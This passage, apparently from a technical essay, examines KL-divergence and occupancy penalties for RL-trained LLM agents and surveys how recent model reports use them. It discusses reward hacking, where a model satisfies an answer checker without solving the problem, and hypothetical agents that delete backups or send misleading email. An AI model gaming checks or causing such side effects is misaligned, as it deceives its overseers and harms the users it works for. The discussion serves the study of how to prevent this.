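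To see why, take a transcript h that ends with the agent's action at step t. Its probability is

P(h) = P(prompt) × (product of the agent's action probabilities) × (product of the tools' output probabilities)

The new policy and the base policy use the same prompts and tools, so only the action probabilities differ. When one probability is divided by the other, everything else cancels:

ln [P_new(h) / P_base(h)] = the sum, over steps 0 to t, of ln [π_new(action) / π_base(action)]

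A transcript contains its own history, so it can occur at only one step and in only one way. Its occupancy is (1 − γ)γᵗP(h), and the factor (1 − γ)γᵗ cancels from the ratio as well. Now average over the new policy's transcripts. The term for step i becomes Kᵢ, the expected KL divergence between the two action distributions at that step. It appears in every transcript that runs to step i or beyond, so its total weight is (1 − γ)(γⁱ + γⁱ⁺¹ + …), which equals γⁱ. Therefore

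KL between occupancy measures = K₀ + γK₁ + γ²K₂ + …

This is the usual action penalty, up to a constant factor. Random tool outputs make no difference.

The penalties differ when many transcripts lead to the same state, such as the contents of a disk. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives a formula that applies here. The KL divergence over full texts equals the divergence over the states they lead to, plus the average divergence between texts that lead to the same state. The divergence over texts is therefore never smaller than the divergence over states.

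Suppose the base agent deletes a backup in 1% of its sessions. Agent A deletes it equally often but writes in a different style, which gives it a KL divergence of 20 from the base agent when measured over transcripts. Agent B deletes the backup in half its sessions and otherwise behaves like the base agent, so its divergence is 1.61 whether measured over transcripts or over the contents of the disk. A penalty on transcript divergence is about twelve times larger for A than for B, even though A does no more damage than the base agent. A's divergence over disk contents is zero, so a penalty on that measure applies only to B.

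The forecast is therefore right only for some choices of state. A transcript penalty registers B's deletions, but one strong enough to prevent them will also suppress harmless changes of style. The disk penalty avoids this but misses harm that leaves no trace on the disk, such as a misleading email.

Chi-squared divergence compounds over steps, whereas KL divergence adds. If each of 500 tokens independently contributes a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the sum over tokens is 5, but the divergence for the whole response is 1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1, or about 144. Long agent transcripts would make this number very large and hard to estimate, which is another reason to define the state more narrowly.

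### What developers do now

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty rather than replacing it, especially where a program can check the model's answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, calls removing it common practice and found no over-optimisation or instability as a result. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that recent large open systems "have converged on omitting this term". *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omitted it because two GPUs did not have enough memory to hold the base model as well.

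Others keep some KL penalty. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), a paper on a Hebrew language model, lists a coefficient of 0.01. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that training on mathematics can work better with a weak penalty or none.

A KL penalty remains more common where a learned reward model supplies the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as a typical part of RLHF. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a small KL penalty helped when RLHF training collapsed early. With a stronger, 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without the penalty or other stabilising measures, and the results were as good or slightly better. That fits the formula λ = σ√(1 − r²), in which a better proxy needs a weaker penalty.

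Some of the disappointing results with the KL penalty may come from how developers implement it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that one common implementation gives biased gradients, and that unbiased versions performed better in its tests. DeepSeek corrected a bias of this kind in its training.

Checkable answers don't rule out hacking either, since a model can learn to satisfy the checker without solving the problem. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) concludes that a KL penalty is "not a free defense" against this. The penalty keeps the model close to the base model's mix of honest and hacked solutions, which helps only if that mix is better than what training would otherwise reach. In one experiment, where training was already reducing hacking, a stronger KL penalty cancelled the reduction and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

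None of these training reports describes a chi-squared or occupancy penalty. Some research on agents comes closer. *SAT* (2026), on training teams of language models, bounds the change in occupancy at each update, but does so by limiting the KL divergence between action distributions in each state. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises the states an agent visits, but the penalty is for repeated observations, to stop agents getting stuck in loops, and involves no comparison with a base policy.

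Developers can discourage unwanted changes to an agent's environment more directly by penalising them in the reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training a tool-using agent with no KL term. The reward is mainly the share of a task's requirements that the agent meets, but an unrequested side effect reduces it to zero or less. This method needs a checker that can recognise side effects in every task, whereas an occupancy penalty would need sample runs from a trusted agent and a decision about what counts as the state.
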